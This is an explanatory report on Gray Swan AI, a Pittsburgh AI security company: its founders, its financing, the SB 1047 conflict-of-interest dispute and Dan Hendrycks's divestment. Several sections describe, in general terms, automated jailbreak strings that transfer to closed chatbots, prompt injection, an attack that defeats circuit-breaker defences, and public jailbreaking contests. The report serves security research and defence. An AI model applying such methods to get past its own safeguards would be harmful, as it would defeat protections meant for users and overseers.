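# The early financing of Gray Swan AI and Dan Hendrycks's divestment in 2024

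## What is Gray Swan AI, and who founded it?

Gray Swan AI is a security company in Pittsburgh that tests artificial intelligence models for weaknesses and sells software that protects them against attack. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University founded it, and it launched publicly in July 2024.

Within days, critics asked whether Dan Hendrycks, a co-founder and adviser, stood to make money from SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most expensive AI models. Hendrycks also directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit. Its linked lobbying organisation, the CAIS Action Fund, was co-sponsoring the bill. On 25 July 2024 Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire financial stake in the company.

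The company's name plays on "black swan", the common term for a shock that nobody foresaw. Co-founder Zico Kolter describes a grey swan as "an unlikely event you can kind of see coming", according to The Indie Feed's *AI Security* (2026), a summary of a podcast interview with him and co-founder Matt Fredrikson. They have in mind a large, publicly reported breach by prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as an email or a web page.

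Gray Swan looks for weaknesses in AI models themselves, while much of the computer security industry now uses AI to defend ordinary software. Gray Swan's staff attack models with permission, a practice known as red teaming, to find jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model break its own safety rules.

### The founders

Gray Swan's current leadership page lists only two people as co-founders, chief executive Fredrikson and chief scientist Kolter. In its launch announcement, Gray Swan (2024) wrote that its leadership team included two Carnegie Mellon faculty members and two founders of the Center for AI Safety, but did not name them.

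The two faculty members are Fredrikson and Kolter. Fredrikson was an associate professor at Carnegie Mellon when the research behind the company appeared in 2023. Kolter was a professor of computer science there and became head of the machine learning department in June 2024.

When Kolter joined the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in August 2024, OpenAI (2024) gave Kolter's position at Gray Swan as "Chief Technical Advisor" and did not mention a founding role. A Pittsburgh press report, The Bradford Era's *CMU director Zico Kolter joins OpenAI board focused on safety* (2024), used the same title. Datadog's *Zico Kolter*, a later speaker biography from a software company, lists Kolter as both co-founder and chief technical adviser. Kolter apparently helped to start the company and then worked for it as an adviser while keeping the university post.

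Andy Zou was a doctoral student of Kolter and Fredrikson at Carnegie Mellon. The author page *Andy Zou* on AI Frontiers, which published an article by Zou in April 2025, lists Zou as co-founder and chief technology officer of Gray Swan. That credit dates from after the launch, but Zou was working at the company by June 2024, when a research paper listed Zou's Gray Swan email address as the contact for readers. The paper also listed Zou as affiliated with the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), so Zou may be the second CAIS founder in the launch announcement, though the company did not say so.

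The evidence that a fourth researcher, Zifan Wang, was a founder is much weaker. Wang took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2023, with Fredrikson as one of two supervisors, and co-wrote the jailbreak research that made the group known. But Wang's personal website, which includes a later research post at Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, doesn't mention Gray Swan. *Zifan Wang*, an entry in the business directory The Org, lists a period as a research engineer at the Center for AI Safety but no role at Gray Swan. Two other people named Wang, Justin and Rowan, did work on a Gray Swan paper in 2024, which may have caused some confusion. The available evidence doesn't support listing Zifan Wang as a founder.

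Hendrycks's title became part of the dispute. Pirate Wires, an online technology publication, reported on 17 July 2024 that the company's website listed him as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor". Eight days later, the company referred to him in a statement only as an adviser.

The founding year is also uncertain. *Gray Swan Ai*, a jobs listing from Madrona, one of the company's later investors, gives 2023, but accounts of the company more often start in 2024. The company existed before its launch, since its researchers were publishing under its name in June 2024.

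### The research behind the company

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. By 2023 users had found many ways around those refusals, mostly by trial and error, and developers could respond to each one as they learned of it. Fredrikson, Kolter, Zou, Wang and their co-authors showed that a computer could find these workarounds automatically. Their method generated strings of text that made a model far more likely to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, and one string could work for many requests. Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models* describes the method in general terms.

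The main result was that these jailbreaks also worked on models they weren't designed for. The team developed them on open models, which anyone can download and inspect. Wang then tried the attack on ChatGPT, whose inner workings OpenAI keeps private, and to the group's surprise it worked. It also worked on Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. Keeping a model private therefore offered little defence, because an attacker could develop a jailbreak on a smaller public one. The New York Times (2023) covered the finding that July.

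Fredrikson thought a chatbot that produced offensive text was a limited problem, but that the same weakness would matter more once such models ran systems that act without human supervision. He said nobody yet had a convincing way to stop the attacks. Kolter told the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette*, "You can't rely on companies to do all their own auditing." He was talking about AI developers in general, months before SB 1047 existed, but the remark shows that the founders were thinking about outside checks early on.

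A defence followed in June 2024, when Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) published *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. They began by criticising existing methods. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but the harmful ability remains if a jailbreak gets past the refusal. Adversarial training, which trains a model on known attacks, often fails against new ones and tends to make the model less capable.

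Circuit breakers instead act on a language model's internal representations, the long lists of numbers into which the model converts text. Zou and colleagues reasoned that the representations behind a harmful answer do not depend on which of many possible attacks produced it. Training that disrupts those representations therefore does not require knowing the attack in advance.

They began with two copies of a model, one frozen and one that they could change, and trained the second on two sets of examples:

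- For harmful text, the training penalises the changed model when its representations point in the same direction as the original's. The penalty is the cosine similarity of the two, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It stops at zero, so there is no reward for pushing them further apart.
- For ordinary conversations and proper refusals, the training penalises any distance between the two copies, so that the model keeps its normal abilities.

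The total penalty is a weighted sum of the two terms. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with both weighted equally. When the finished model begins a harmful answer, its internal state becomes useless for continuing it, and the answer breaks down.

In the group's own tests, attacks on a small version of Llama 3, a model that Meta had released for anyone to download, succeeded 38.1% of the time on average. Attacks on Cygnet, a version of that model with circuit breakers and some further controls, succeeded 0.8% of the time. These averages cover nine kinds of attack and one run with no attack. Zou and colleagues described the improvement as approximately two orders of magnitude, or about 100-fold, but the average fell about 48-fold, which is still a very large drop. Cygnet also scored slightly better than the original on the two general ability tests they reported.

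Gray Swan launched with a promising defence, circuit breakers, that other researchers had only begun to test. In July, Schwinn (2024) reported in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* that one class of attack, after a few simple changes, succeeded every time against models with circuit breakers. The attack requires direct access to the numbers inside the model, which a person typing into a chat window does not have, and Zou and colleagues had called that threat unrealistically strong. Schwinn accepted that the result might not carry over to ordinary misuse, but concluded that the original claims of robustness might be too high.

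### The launch and the first products

Gray Swan dated its launch announcement Tuesday, 16 July 2024, and Pirate Wires gave the same day for the launch in an article written that Wednesday. Until then the company had been in "stealth", meaning it worked without publicity. It launched with two products, which correspond closely to the two strands of research.

Shade is an automated testing tool. A company that builds a product on an AI model can run Shade against the product repeatedly, including after each change, to learn which attacks succeed. Gray Swan promised to keep adding new attack methods as researchers developed them. It said Shade would cover threats that human testers would miss, and by 2026 Kolter was claiming that Shade had become better than people at breaking models.

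Gray Swan offered Cygnet, the hardened version of Llama 3 from the circuit-breaker paper, both as a product and as an "illustration" of what its engineers could do. Anyone could try it free on the company's website, and customers could pay to use it in bulk, at a price based on the amount of text. Gray Swan also invited other companies to request the same treatment for their own models. Cygnal, which the company sells today, has a similar name but is a separate filter. It sits between the user, the model and any tools the model operates, and blocks whatever breaks the customer's rules.

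Gray Swan's testing and protection have different buyers. In *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter*, an undated conversation with the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, Kolter said that the large AI laboratories buy the company's testing but prefer to build their own defences, since they regard safety as part of their core technology. The market for protection is other businesses, whose needs vary. For instance, a firm with a customer service chatbot may not want it to write computer code on request, though writing code is not dangerous. As Kolter described them, neither business depended on a law to create demand.

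### How a university spin-out raises money

A spin-out is a company that researchers set up to sell something developed from their academic work. The university often owns the relevant patents or software and licenses them to the company for a fee, a small shareholding or both. A young company has little cash, so it pays people partly in equity (a share of ownership).

Founders normally divide most of the first shares among themselves. Advisers, who may work only a few hours a month, usually receive far less. Both groups commonly earn their shares over several years, and a person who leaves early keeps only part of the grant. The title "co-founder" or "adviser" is therefore only a rough guide to how much a particular person owned.

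The company then raises outside money in rounds. The seed round is the first substantial sale of shares to outside investors, and it typically pays for a first product and a few employees. The Series A is the larger round that usually follows, once the company has some customers or other evidence of demand. Each round implies a valuation, which is a price for the whole company. The post-money valuation equals the pre-money valuation plus the new investment.

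For example, suppose a company has 10 million shares and one founder owns 2 million of them, or 20%. Seed investors put in $2 million at a pre-money valuation of $8 million, so each share costs 80 cents and the company issues 2.5 million new ones. The founder still has 2 million shares, but now out of 12.5 million, which is 16%. If the company later raises a Series A of $10 million at a pre-money valuation of $40 million, the founder's stake falls to 12.8%.

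This fall in percentage is called dilution. Each round multiplies the old percentage by the pre-money valuation divided by the post-money valuation, which is 8/10 in the first case and 40/50 in the second. The founder's stake in the example still rose in value, from $1.6 million after the seed round to $6.4 million after the Series A, because the company's valuation rose faster than the percentage fell.

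Those values are on paper, since shares in a private company have no open market. Investors also often hold a class of share that pays out before the founders' shares if someone buys the company cheaply. Divesting means disposing of a stake by selling it, giving it away or surrendering it. Someone who divests before the Series A gives up any later rise in the stake's value.

Gray Swan reached that stage in 2026, when Link (2026) announced a $40 million Series A in *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*. In October, Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the company was helping Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their models before release. It had just rebuilt Arena, its public contest in which people try to trick AI models, around agents, which are AI systems that browse the web and take actions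 for a user. It also runs private contests for the labs, in which vetted participants sign nondisclosure agreements and sometimes test models without their usual safeguards.

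## Who paid for the company's early years, and how much?

Magarac Venture Partners, a Pittsburgh venture capital firm, is the only confirmed early investor in Gray Swan. No public source establishes how much outside money the company raised before 2026. It is not known to have announced a seed round, and nobody with direct knowledge has published the size of one or named its lead investor. The best-documented early money came from a customer, the UK government, which awarded Gray Swan a £440,000 contract that began in June 2024.

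### The one confirmed early investor

Gray Swan confirmed Magarac's earlier investment almost two years after the launch. Announcing the Series A for the company on 28 May 2026, Link called Magarac an "existing investor". Madrona, one of the round's two lead investors, used the same words in *Defining The Frontier of AI Security*. Both were parties to the deal and would have known who already had a stake. Neither gave the date or amount of Magarac's earlier investment.

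The form of that investment is also unknown. Young companies often raise their first money through agreements that convert into shares at a later round, usually on terms that favour the investor. Someone who invested this way could be called an "existing investor" even if the company had never held a seed round at an agreed valuation. The term would also fit whether Magarac invested in 2023, before the launch, or in late 2025.

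Fundable's database entry *Magarac Venture Partners* includes Gray Swan among the firm's notable investments. It gives a total of six investments since 2021, with Magarac as lead investor in four. Magarac could therefore have led an early round for Gray Swan, but the entry doesn't show which four it led and gives no dates or sums. Gray Swan fits the firm's description of itself, in PR Newswire's *Magarac Venture Partners leads funding round for new retail startup Netail*, as an investor in early-stage companies in robotics, AI, business software and health technology. No statement by Magarac about the investment has come to light.

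### Figures that only databases give

The most specific figure for a seed round is about $5.5 million, from Tool Directory, a website that lists AI software. Its entry names Pillar VC, a venture capital firm, as the lead investor and attributes the total to "the most recent disclosure" without identifying it. The entry also swaps the company's two main products, describing Cygnal as the testing tool and Shade as the defence, so it probably did not come from anyone close to the company. It links to Crunchbase, a larger database of startups, which may be where the figure originated.

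A securities filing could show how much the company raised. US companies that sell shares privately often rely on Regulation D, a set of exemptions from full public registration. They must then file a short notice, Form D, with the SEC, the US markets regulator, within 15 days of the first sale. The form gives the size of the offering and the amount sold. It doesn't normally list the investors, so it could support the $5.5 million figure without confirming that Pillar VC was involved.

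Tool Directory cites no such filing. Even if none exists, the company could still have raised a seed round, because some private sales fall under other exemptions and some companies fail to file. The SEC has charged three firms for not filing, including the financial technology company Pipe Technologies.

Pillar VC is not known to have confirmed an investment in Gray Swan. Its absence from the list of Series A investors does not rule out an earlier investment, because the list covers only firms that took part in the 2026 round. The company's notice of a Forbes article about it in October 2024 contains no funding figure. The $5.5 million figure is therefore best attributed to the directory and described as unconfirmed.

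Another database entry gives $10 million for "Gray Swan Security Inc." of San Francisco. That is the legal name of the Pittsburgh company, although the entry lists a different city. Gray Swan's *Terms of Service* (2024), last updated on 8 July 2024, are a contract between the customer and "Gray Swan Security Inc." Gray Swan's *Privacy Policy* (2024), updated on the day of the launch, uses the same name. Preqin's *Gray Swan Security Inc*, an entry in a database of private investments, places the business in Pittsburgh and links to Gray Swan's website.

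The San Francisco entry therefore probably describes the same company with a wrong or outdated address. The $10 million figure remains uncertain because no known document supports it, but the name is not a reason to dismiss it. The $10 million and the $5.5 million could be conflicting figures for the same money, so adding them could count it twice.

Preqin shows its figure for total funding only to subscribers. Its public description mentions "recent funding" alongside a plan to expand in Asia and Europe by the end of 2024. This is weak evidence of an investment in 2024 or earlier, and the description names no round or investor. Simplify's *Gray Swan*, a profile on a jobs site, puts total funding at $40 million, which equals the Series A alone and leaves out whatever Magarac invested earlier.

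### The UK government contract

Contracts Finder (2024), the British government's register of public contracts, lists the UK contract as a £440,000 award (roughly $560,000 at the time) from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology for work from 28 June to 27 October 2024. The work therefore started almost three weeks before Gray Swan's public launch, and the average of £110,000 a month could have paid for a small staff.

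The register misspells the supplier as "Grey Swan Security Inc" and gives an address in Wilmington, Delaware. Many US companies register in Delaware and operate elsewhere, so the address does not suggest a different business. BidStats' *aisi dsit offensive cyber capability and agent safeguards measurement* (2024), a copy of the notice on a site that tracks public tenders, confirms that the supplier is Gray Swan, because the attached contract file has the company's usual spelling, "Gray_Swan", in its name. "AISI" in the title refers to the AI Safety Institute, the department's unit for testing advanced AI models.

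The department wanted two sets of tests. The first would measure how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. It would use private "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the player must break into a practice system to find a hidden item, and a longer exercise that simulated a whole attack. The second would measure how easily an attacker could get past an AI agent's safeguards, a subject close to the founders' research on jailbreaks.

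The department bought the work through a dynamic purchasing system, a standing list of approved suppliers. Officials can hold a short competition among those suppliers or buy from one directly, and the notice doesn't show which they did here. The deadline was 7 May 2024, so Gray Swan was seeking government work at least two months before it launched.

The notice gives an award date of 28 August 2024, which must be wrong because it is later than both the start of the contract and the notice's publication on 8 August. The notice lists the contract's total value as £440,000 but does not show what the department eventually paid.

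### The AI laboratories as customers

Gray Swan was also earning money from private customers, or preparing to. Its July 2024 terms required customers to pay before they could build its models into their own software. The number who paid is unknown.

Testing for the large AI laboratories probably mattered more. In October 2024 Gray Swan (2024) described its work as securing models for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a later company profile for the AI Summit, a trade conference in New York, Gray Swan started by red teaming for laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which led it to build Arena, its public contest. Arena opened in September 2024, so at least some of the testing would have taken place by that summer. However, the profile is advertising and may include customers that came later.

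The fees are not public. Madrona reported in May 2026 that Gray Swan's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of subscriptions and similar continuing contracts, had grown more than tenfold over the previous two quarters. This measure usually leaves out one-off projects. Half a year before the Series A, it was less than a tenth of its May 2026 level. Subscriptions therefore probably paid for little of the company's first year. One-off testing and investors' money are likelier sources.

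OpenAI pays Gray Swan, which Kolter helps run, to help test the safety of its models before release. Kolter, who joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, also chairs its Safety and Security Committee, according to Wing Venture Capital's *Investing in Gray Swan*. The four-member committee oversees those releases and can halt the release of a model it considers unsafe.

This is a potential conflict of interest because OpenAI's staff might be inclined to hire a director's company, and a committee chair might be slower to question test results from that company. The usual precaution is for directors to recuse themselves from decisions that affect a business in which they have an interest. No known published rule requires Kolter to do this for Gray Swan, though OpenAI may have a private arrangement. It is unclear whether OpenAI became a customer before or after Kolter joined the board.

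Gray Swan's investors treated the connection as an advantage. Wing said a competitor could not get a chief scientist at the centre of AI governance through hiring or partnerships. Madrona mentioned the board seat twice and listed OpenAI among the customers, but did not discuss a conflict of interest.

### Prize money

Arena's first contest, in September 2024, offered $40,000 in prizes to people who could jailbreak AI models. That money was for contestants, so it is not evidence of revenue or investment.

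The prizes later grew, and AI developers began to pay for them. Kahn reported that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes offered in October 2026, in Gray Swan's largest contest up to then. Sponsorship covers the cost of the prizes, but Gray Swan does not keep the money that goes to winners. It may charge sponsors a separate fee for running a contest, though it has not published one.

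According to Gray Swan's *Latest News*, the company ran a contest with the UK's AI Safety Institute in 2025, and the institute's US counterpart joined as a co-judge that April. The US institute's role as a judge is not evidence that it provided funding.

The individual sums can be small. Forbes' *This AI Startup’s Army Of 15,000 Hackers Pressure Test Claude* reports that security engineer Kameron Bettridge had earned $10,000 from more than 1,000 challenges over almost a year, less than $10 each. Bettridge worked full-time at the games company Blizzard Entertainment and first took part for fun.

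By May 2026 contestants had produced more than a million records of realistic attacks, which Gray Swan uses to train the models behind Shade and Cygnal. The prize money therefore partly pays for training data, and sponsors have provided some of that money.

### What the Series A adds

The Series A is the first investment in Gray Swan with a confirmed amount. The company raised $40 million in a round led jointly by Wing and Madrona. Magarac invested again, and four other firms or investment arms took part:

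- Obvious Ventures, a venture capital firm
- Snowflake Ventures, which belongs to the data company Snowflake
- Hudson River Trading, a financial trading firm
- Samsung Next, which belongs to the electronics company Samsung

None of the AI laboratories that Gray Swan tests for is on the list. Snowflake also offers Gray Swan's protection to its own customers. Link wrote that the new money would pay for sales, closer work with the laboratories and more staff. Gray Swan had more than 20 customers by then.

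Neither the company nor the two lead investors gave a valuation in their announcements. Forbes reportedly gave a figure of $200 million. If that is the post-money valuation, the new shares came to 20% of the company, and an earlier shareholder with 10% who bought no shares in the round would have fallen to 8%. If it is the pre-money valuation, the company was worth $240 million after the investment, the new shares came to about 16.7%, and the same shareholder would have fallen to about 8.3%.

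None of this shows what Magarac paid for its first stake. A Series A round usually follows a seed round, but the label doesn't prove that one took place, and a later price doesn't show what an earlier one was. The 2026 price reflected customers and revenue that Gray Swan did not have at its launch. Applying it to shares held in July 2024, including those Hendrycks gave up, would greatly overstate what they were likely to fetch at the time.

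## Could Gray Swan have profited from SB 1047?

SB 1047 could have made money for Gray Swan, probably by increasing demand for its testing. The company was unlikely to sell the audits that the bill required. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, so Gray Swan received neither kind of income. The dispute over Hendrycks was about the financial interest he had while the legislature was still considering the bill.

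State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May, and both houses approved an amended version at the end of August. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write a safety plan before training a model, test whether it could cause a catastrophe, and be able to shut it down. Governor Newsom objected that the bill singled out models based on their size, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings.

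### Hendrycks and the CAIS Action Fund

Hendrycks campaigned openly for the bill while directing CAIS. Soon after Wiener introduced it, Hendrycks posted a detailed defence of its provisions and linked to a page, paid for by the CAIS Action Fund, that urged visitors to contact their legislators. On 2 July he testified for the bill before the Assembly Judiciary Committee, which passed it the same day, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner.

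Gray Swan's website called Hendrycks a co-founder, but when critics raised the conflict of interest on social media that month, he described himself only as "an advisor". This was accurate but omitted that he was also a co-founder, and co-founders usually hold larger stakes than advisors.

In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is its author, and a sponsor is an outside group that proposes or backs it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis of the bill, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), lists the CAIS Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice as the bill's sponsors.

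Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, described the group's part in drafting the bill on a podcast in May 2024. Wiener had published an outline in 2023 and asked the sponsors to help fill it in. They gave technical advice, Calvin said, but "Wiener and his staff made the final call on all of the inclusions". Pirate Wires quoted this and still concluded that the Action Fund had written the bill "in all but name". Calvin had an interest in playing down the group's influence, and technical advisers can shape a technical bill a great deal without making the final decisions. No known public drafting record establishes who wrote which clause.

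The Assembly committee's analysis for a hearing on 18 June lists "requiring third party audits beginning in 2028" among the committee's own amendments. The audit requirement, which mattered most to the accusation, therefore seems to have come from legislators four months after the bill was introduced. Committees often negotiate amendments with a bill's author, though, so the sponsors may still have had a say.

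### The accusation

Brandon Gorrell made the case against Hendrycks in Pirate Wires. The argument has five steps:

1. Hendrycks helped to shape SB 1047, through CAIS and its Action Fund.
2. The bill required outside audits.
3. Auditors would need data from tests of AI models.
4. Gray Swan sold Shade, a tool that produces such data.
5. Hendrycks, as a co-founder, could therefore make money from a market that he had helped to create.

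Gorrell called this a potential conflict of interest and presented no evidence that Hendrycks supported audits in order to profit from them. A conflict of interest exists when someone's private stake could affect their public advice, whatever their motives.

Gorrell also argued that Gray Swan could gain "enormous power" over the industry if its tests became the standard for judging models safe. This part of the case is weak, because the bill as it then stood gave testing companies no authority to enforce the safety rules or issue guidance. The state Attorney General would enforce the rules, and a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would issue the guidance, which a testing company could only hope to influence.

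The article also cites a UK government contract as a sign that Gray Swan was already close to regulators. The article's figure for the contract is about £129,000, while the British register lists £440,000, and the difference is unexplained.

Pirate Wires (2024) published the article on 19 July 2024, three days after Gray Swan's launch. One copy is dated June, which must be wrong because the article reports the launch. Another copy has 17 July at the top, but that is the date of Sanjana Friedman's separate guide to the bill.

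Pirate Wires later made two corrections to the article, which had wrongly stated that the Frontier Model Division could designate auditors. An earlier version of the bill did let the division accredit auditors, so Gorrell may have relied on an outdated text.

According to the other correction, Wiener contacted CAIS, CAIS then set up the Action Fund, and Wiener later asked the fund to co-sponsor the bill. Calvin had explained on the podcast that CAIS wanted an organisation that could do more direct policy work, since US law restricts lobbying by charities. The corrected order makes it harder to argue that CAIS sought a legislator to sponsor its bill.

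### What the auditors would have checked

When the article appeared, the current version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) was the one dated 3 July. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists the next version under 19 August.

The July text applied to anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million, or who adapted such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 further operations. The Assembly committee's analysis described the bill's targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The first customers for an audit would have been a few large laboratories, though more developers would have been covered as spending on training rose.

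Each of these developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor's report had to cover the steps the developer had taken to comply, any failures, and the developer's internal controls, including whether the staff responsible for compliance had enough authority. The rules on who could do this work changed twice in three months:

| | 20 June 2024 | 3 July 2024 | Final text |
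|---|---|---|---|
| First audits | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2026 |
| Who could audit | Auditors with state accreditation | Any outside auditor that followed best practices | Any outside auditor that followed best practices and state regulations |
| Who received the results | Frontier Model Division | Frontier Model Division | The Attorney General and the public, with redactions |

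The final text, which the California Legislature passed in August, also allowed the Attorney General to seek penalties against auditors who broke the rules. The state had until 1 January 2027 to issue its auditing regulations, so the first audits could have happened before the regulations existed.

Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists the binding rules and the penalties among the changes but does not mention the earlier start date. Starting the audits two years earlier was the change most favourable to any company hoping to sell them. It came after Hendrycks announced that he would give up his stake in Gray Swan.

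### Hendrycks's reply about the audits

Hendrycks answered his critics by distinguishing two kinds of audit. He wrote that SB 1047 called for the kind that an accounting firm such as PwC carries out, where the question is "did you actually do the stuff you said you did". Gray Swan's expertise is in the other kind, which evaluates whether the testing was good enough.

The July text mostly supports him. It described "an independent audit of compliance", and none of the auditor's listed tasks involved attacking a model. Gorrell's article inaccurately described the audits as assessments of a model's safety and potential harms, when the auditor would have examined the developer's compliance.

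But the distinction is less clear than Hendrycks suggested. The auditor had to check compliance with the whole section of the bill on developers' duties. That section required a developer to name tests "sufficient to provide reasonable assurance" that its model did not pose an unreasonable risk, and to put "reasonable safeguards" in place. To confirm compliance, an auditor would have had to form some view of whether the tests and safeguards were good enough. An accounting firm might well have hired technical specialists to help with that.

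### Could Gray Swan have sold the audits?

The July text did not bar Gray Swan from becoming an auditor. Once the legislature dropped accreditation, any outside firm that followed best practices could have applied for the work.

Hendrycks wrote that offering these audits was "not the intention or the plan" for Gray Swan and that he was not involved in any such efforts. Gorrell pointed out that a plan can change and that Hendrycks had not ruled the audits out. On 25 July, Gray Swan wrote, "We are not and will not be an AI compliance auditing company," and added that it would not design its products to meet the bill's auditing requirements.

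That promise was not legally binding, but it made commercial sense. The developers large enough to need an audit were also the most likely buyers of Gray Swan's tests. If Gray Swan had tested a developer's models and then audited that developer, it would have been checking its own work, which is hard to reconcile with the bill's requirement that auditors be independent. Becoming an auditor could therefore have meant losing customers for its tests in return for yearly audit fees that, under the July text, no developer had to pay until 2028.

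Direct profit from the audits was therefore possible but unlikely.

### Could the bill have increased demand for testing?

Gorrell replied to Hendrycks that the type of audit did not matter much. A firm like PwC could check a developer's records only if the developer had test results to put in them. A tool like Shade could supply those results, so Gray Swan could profit without auditing anyone.

This is the stronger part of the accusation and does not depend on the audit clause. The July text required developers themselves to test their models. Before training a model, a developer had to specify its tests and the results that would count as safe, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm". The bill's definition covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It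 also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or certain crimes by a model acting with little human supervision.

These duties had no 2028 start date. For violations from January 2026, a court could impose a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the maximum for a first violation was about $10 million. That would have given a developer good reason to pay for thorough tests.

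Gray Swan had relevant skills to sell. Finding jailbreaks is one way to test whether a model's safeguards would stop someone seeking help with a weapon. The British government had also just hired the company to measure how well models could carry out cyberattacks, a risk close to one of the bill's categories of harm.

There were limits on the possible gain:

- Developers could do the tests themselves. The bill did not require them to buy tools or hire an outside tester.
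- Large laboratories already tested their models and were beginning to pay Gray Swan for help. The bill would have added only whatever they bought beyond that.
- The bill did not cover most of the businesses that Gray Swan hoped to serve. The company said its products were for developers of any size.

The August amendments probably reduced the gain further. Calvin explained that developers would now face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, so a developer with poor tests and no accident was less likely to be penalized. Developers also no longer had to specify their tests before training, but they had to record them before release, so good testing would still have been useful.

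The bill would therefore probably have created some extra demand if it had become law. There is no public estimate of how much, and no known sales plan or investor document from 2024 treats SB 1047 as a source of revenue.

Gray Swan's July statement only partly addresses this argument. Its promise about auditing requirements does not cover the bill's separate testing duties. On those, the company gave only a general assurance that its business model was "independent from the provisions of the bill". A company can be independent of a law, in that it would survive without it, and still earn more because of it.

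### What happened after the veto

By May 2026, Gray Swan had more than 20 customers and had raised its Series A, although California had never adopted SB 1047's audits. This supports the company's claim that it did not need the bill, but does not show how much more Gray Swan would have earned if Newsom had signed it.

By then the company was using regulation as a selling point. In the Series A announcement, Link wrote that "with global regulatory frameworks tightening", the costs of deploying unsecured AI were rising quickly. This does not contradict the 2024 statement, which was about one bill, but it suggests that the company expects stricter rules to help its sales, much as Gorrell had argued. However, this is one sentence of marketing, and the rest of the announcement focuses more on attacks on AI agents.

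California's later AI safety law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act do not require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require them. Its yearly audits of large developers begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The July 2024 text of SB 1047 also set 1 January 2028 as the start date for audits.

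The Illinois audit is close to the kind that Hendrycks described. The auditor checks whether developers comply with the part of the law on their published safety frameworks, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) explained. But the auditor must also have technical expertise in frontier AI safety, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). An ordinary accounting firm would probably need to hire specialists or bring in a company that has them.

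Gray Swan would have trouble taking the lead role. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, reported that an auditor could have no financial interest in the developer apart from payment for the service. Gray Swan's 2026 announcement names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its platform. If Illinois treats testing fees as a financial interest, the company could not audit those customers while still testing their models.

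Gray Swan is not known to offer compliance audits. The 2026 announcement lists only its security products, Cygnal, Shade and Arena.

The Illinois law may still help the company by giving large developers an extra reason to hire a well-known tester. They must publish summaries of their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Gray Swan was already advertising in May 2026 that 11 recent system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, cited its evaluations.

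## What did Dan Hendrycks give up, and did it remove the conflict?

Hendrycks agreed to give up his entire stake in Gray Swan and to keep advising the company without pay. Once he had disposed of the shares, he could no longer profit if they rose in value, which was his critics' main concern. But he kept his professional ties to the company, and he had already campaigned for SB 1047 for about five months. The size of his stake is not public. A $20 million figure linked to it was a mistake that its author later corrected.

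### The announcement

Gray Swan announced on 25 July 2024 that Hendrycks would divest his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as "an unpaid advisor without equity". The announcement came nine days after the company launched and six days after the Pirate Wires article.

Hendrycks also posted the news on X. Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, reported that he would divest and continue as an unpaid adviser, but did not quote the post or give his reasons. In August 2024 Hendrycks told the technology news site TechCrunch that he had divested "to send a clear signal", and he challenged venture capitalists who opposed the bill to do the same.

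Gray Swan avoided admitting a real conflict by writing "appearance". But shares in a testing company gave Hendrycks a real financial interest in a law that would probably increase demand for testing, whether or not that interest influenced him.

Goldman called Hendrycks an "investor" in Gray Swan, which may be loose wording. There is no other sign that he put his own money into the company.

The announcement came before the August amendments and the final votes, so legislators could have taken it into account. But when Hendrycks testified for the bill on 2 July, Gray Swan had not yet launched, and few people outside the company would have known about his role there. It is unclear whether he told the committee about it.

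### What the company did not disclose

Gray Swan did not give:

- the size of the stake
- whether Hendrycks would sell it, give it away or surrender it to the company
- who would receive it
- when the transfer would be complete

What he gave up depends on how he divested. If he sold the shares, he kept whatever they were worth in 2024 and lost only the later gains. If he gave them away, he received nothing, but the gift could still have left a conflict, depending on who received it. A gift to CAIS, for example, would have given the nonprofit he directs a financial interest in Gray Swan.

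If Hendrycks surrendered his shares, every other owner's percentage would have risen slightly. For instance, if a holder of 5% hands the shares back, someone with 20% ends up with about 21%. He may also have given up some shares he had not yet earned.

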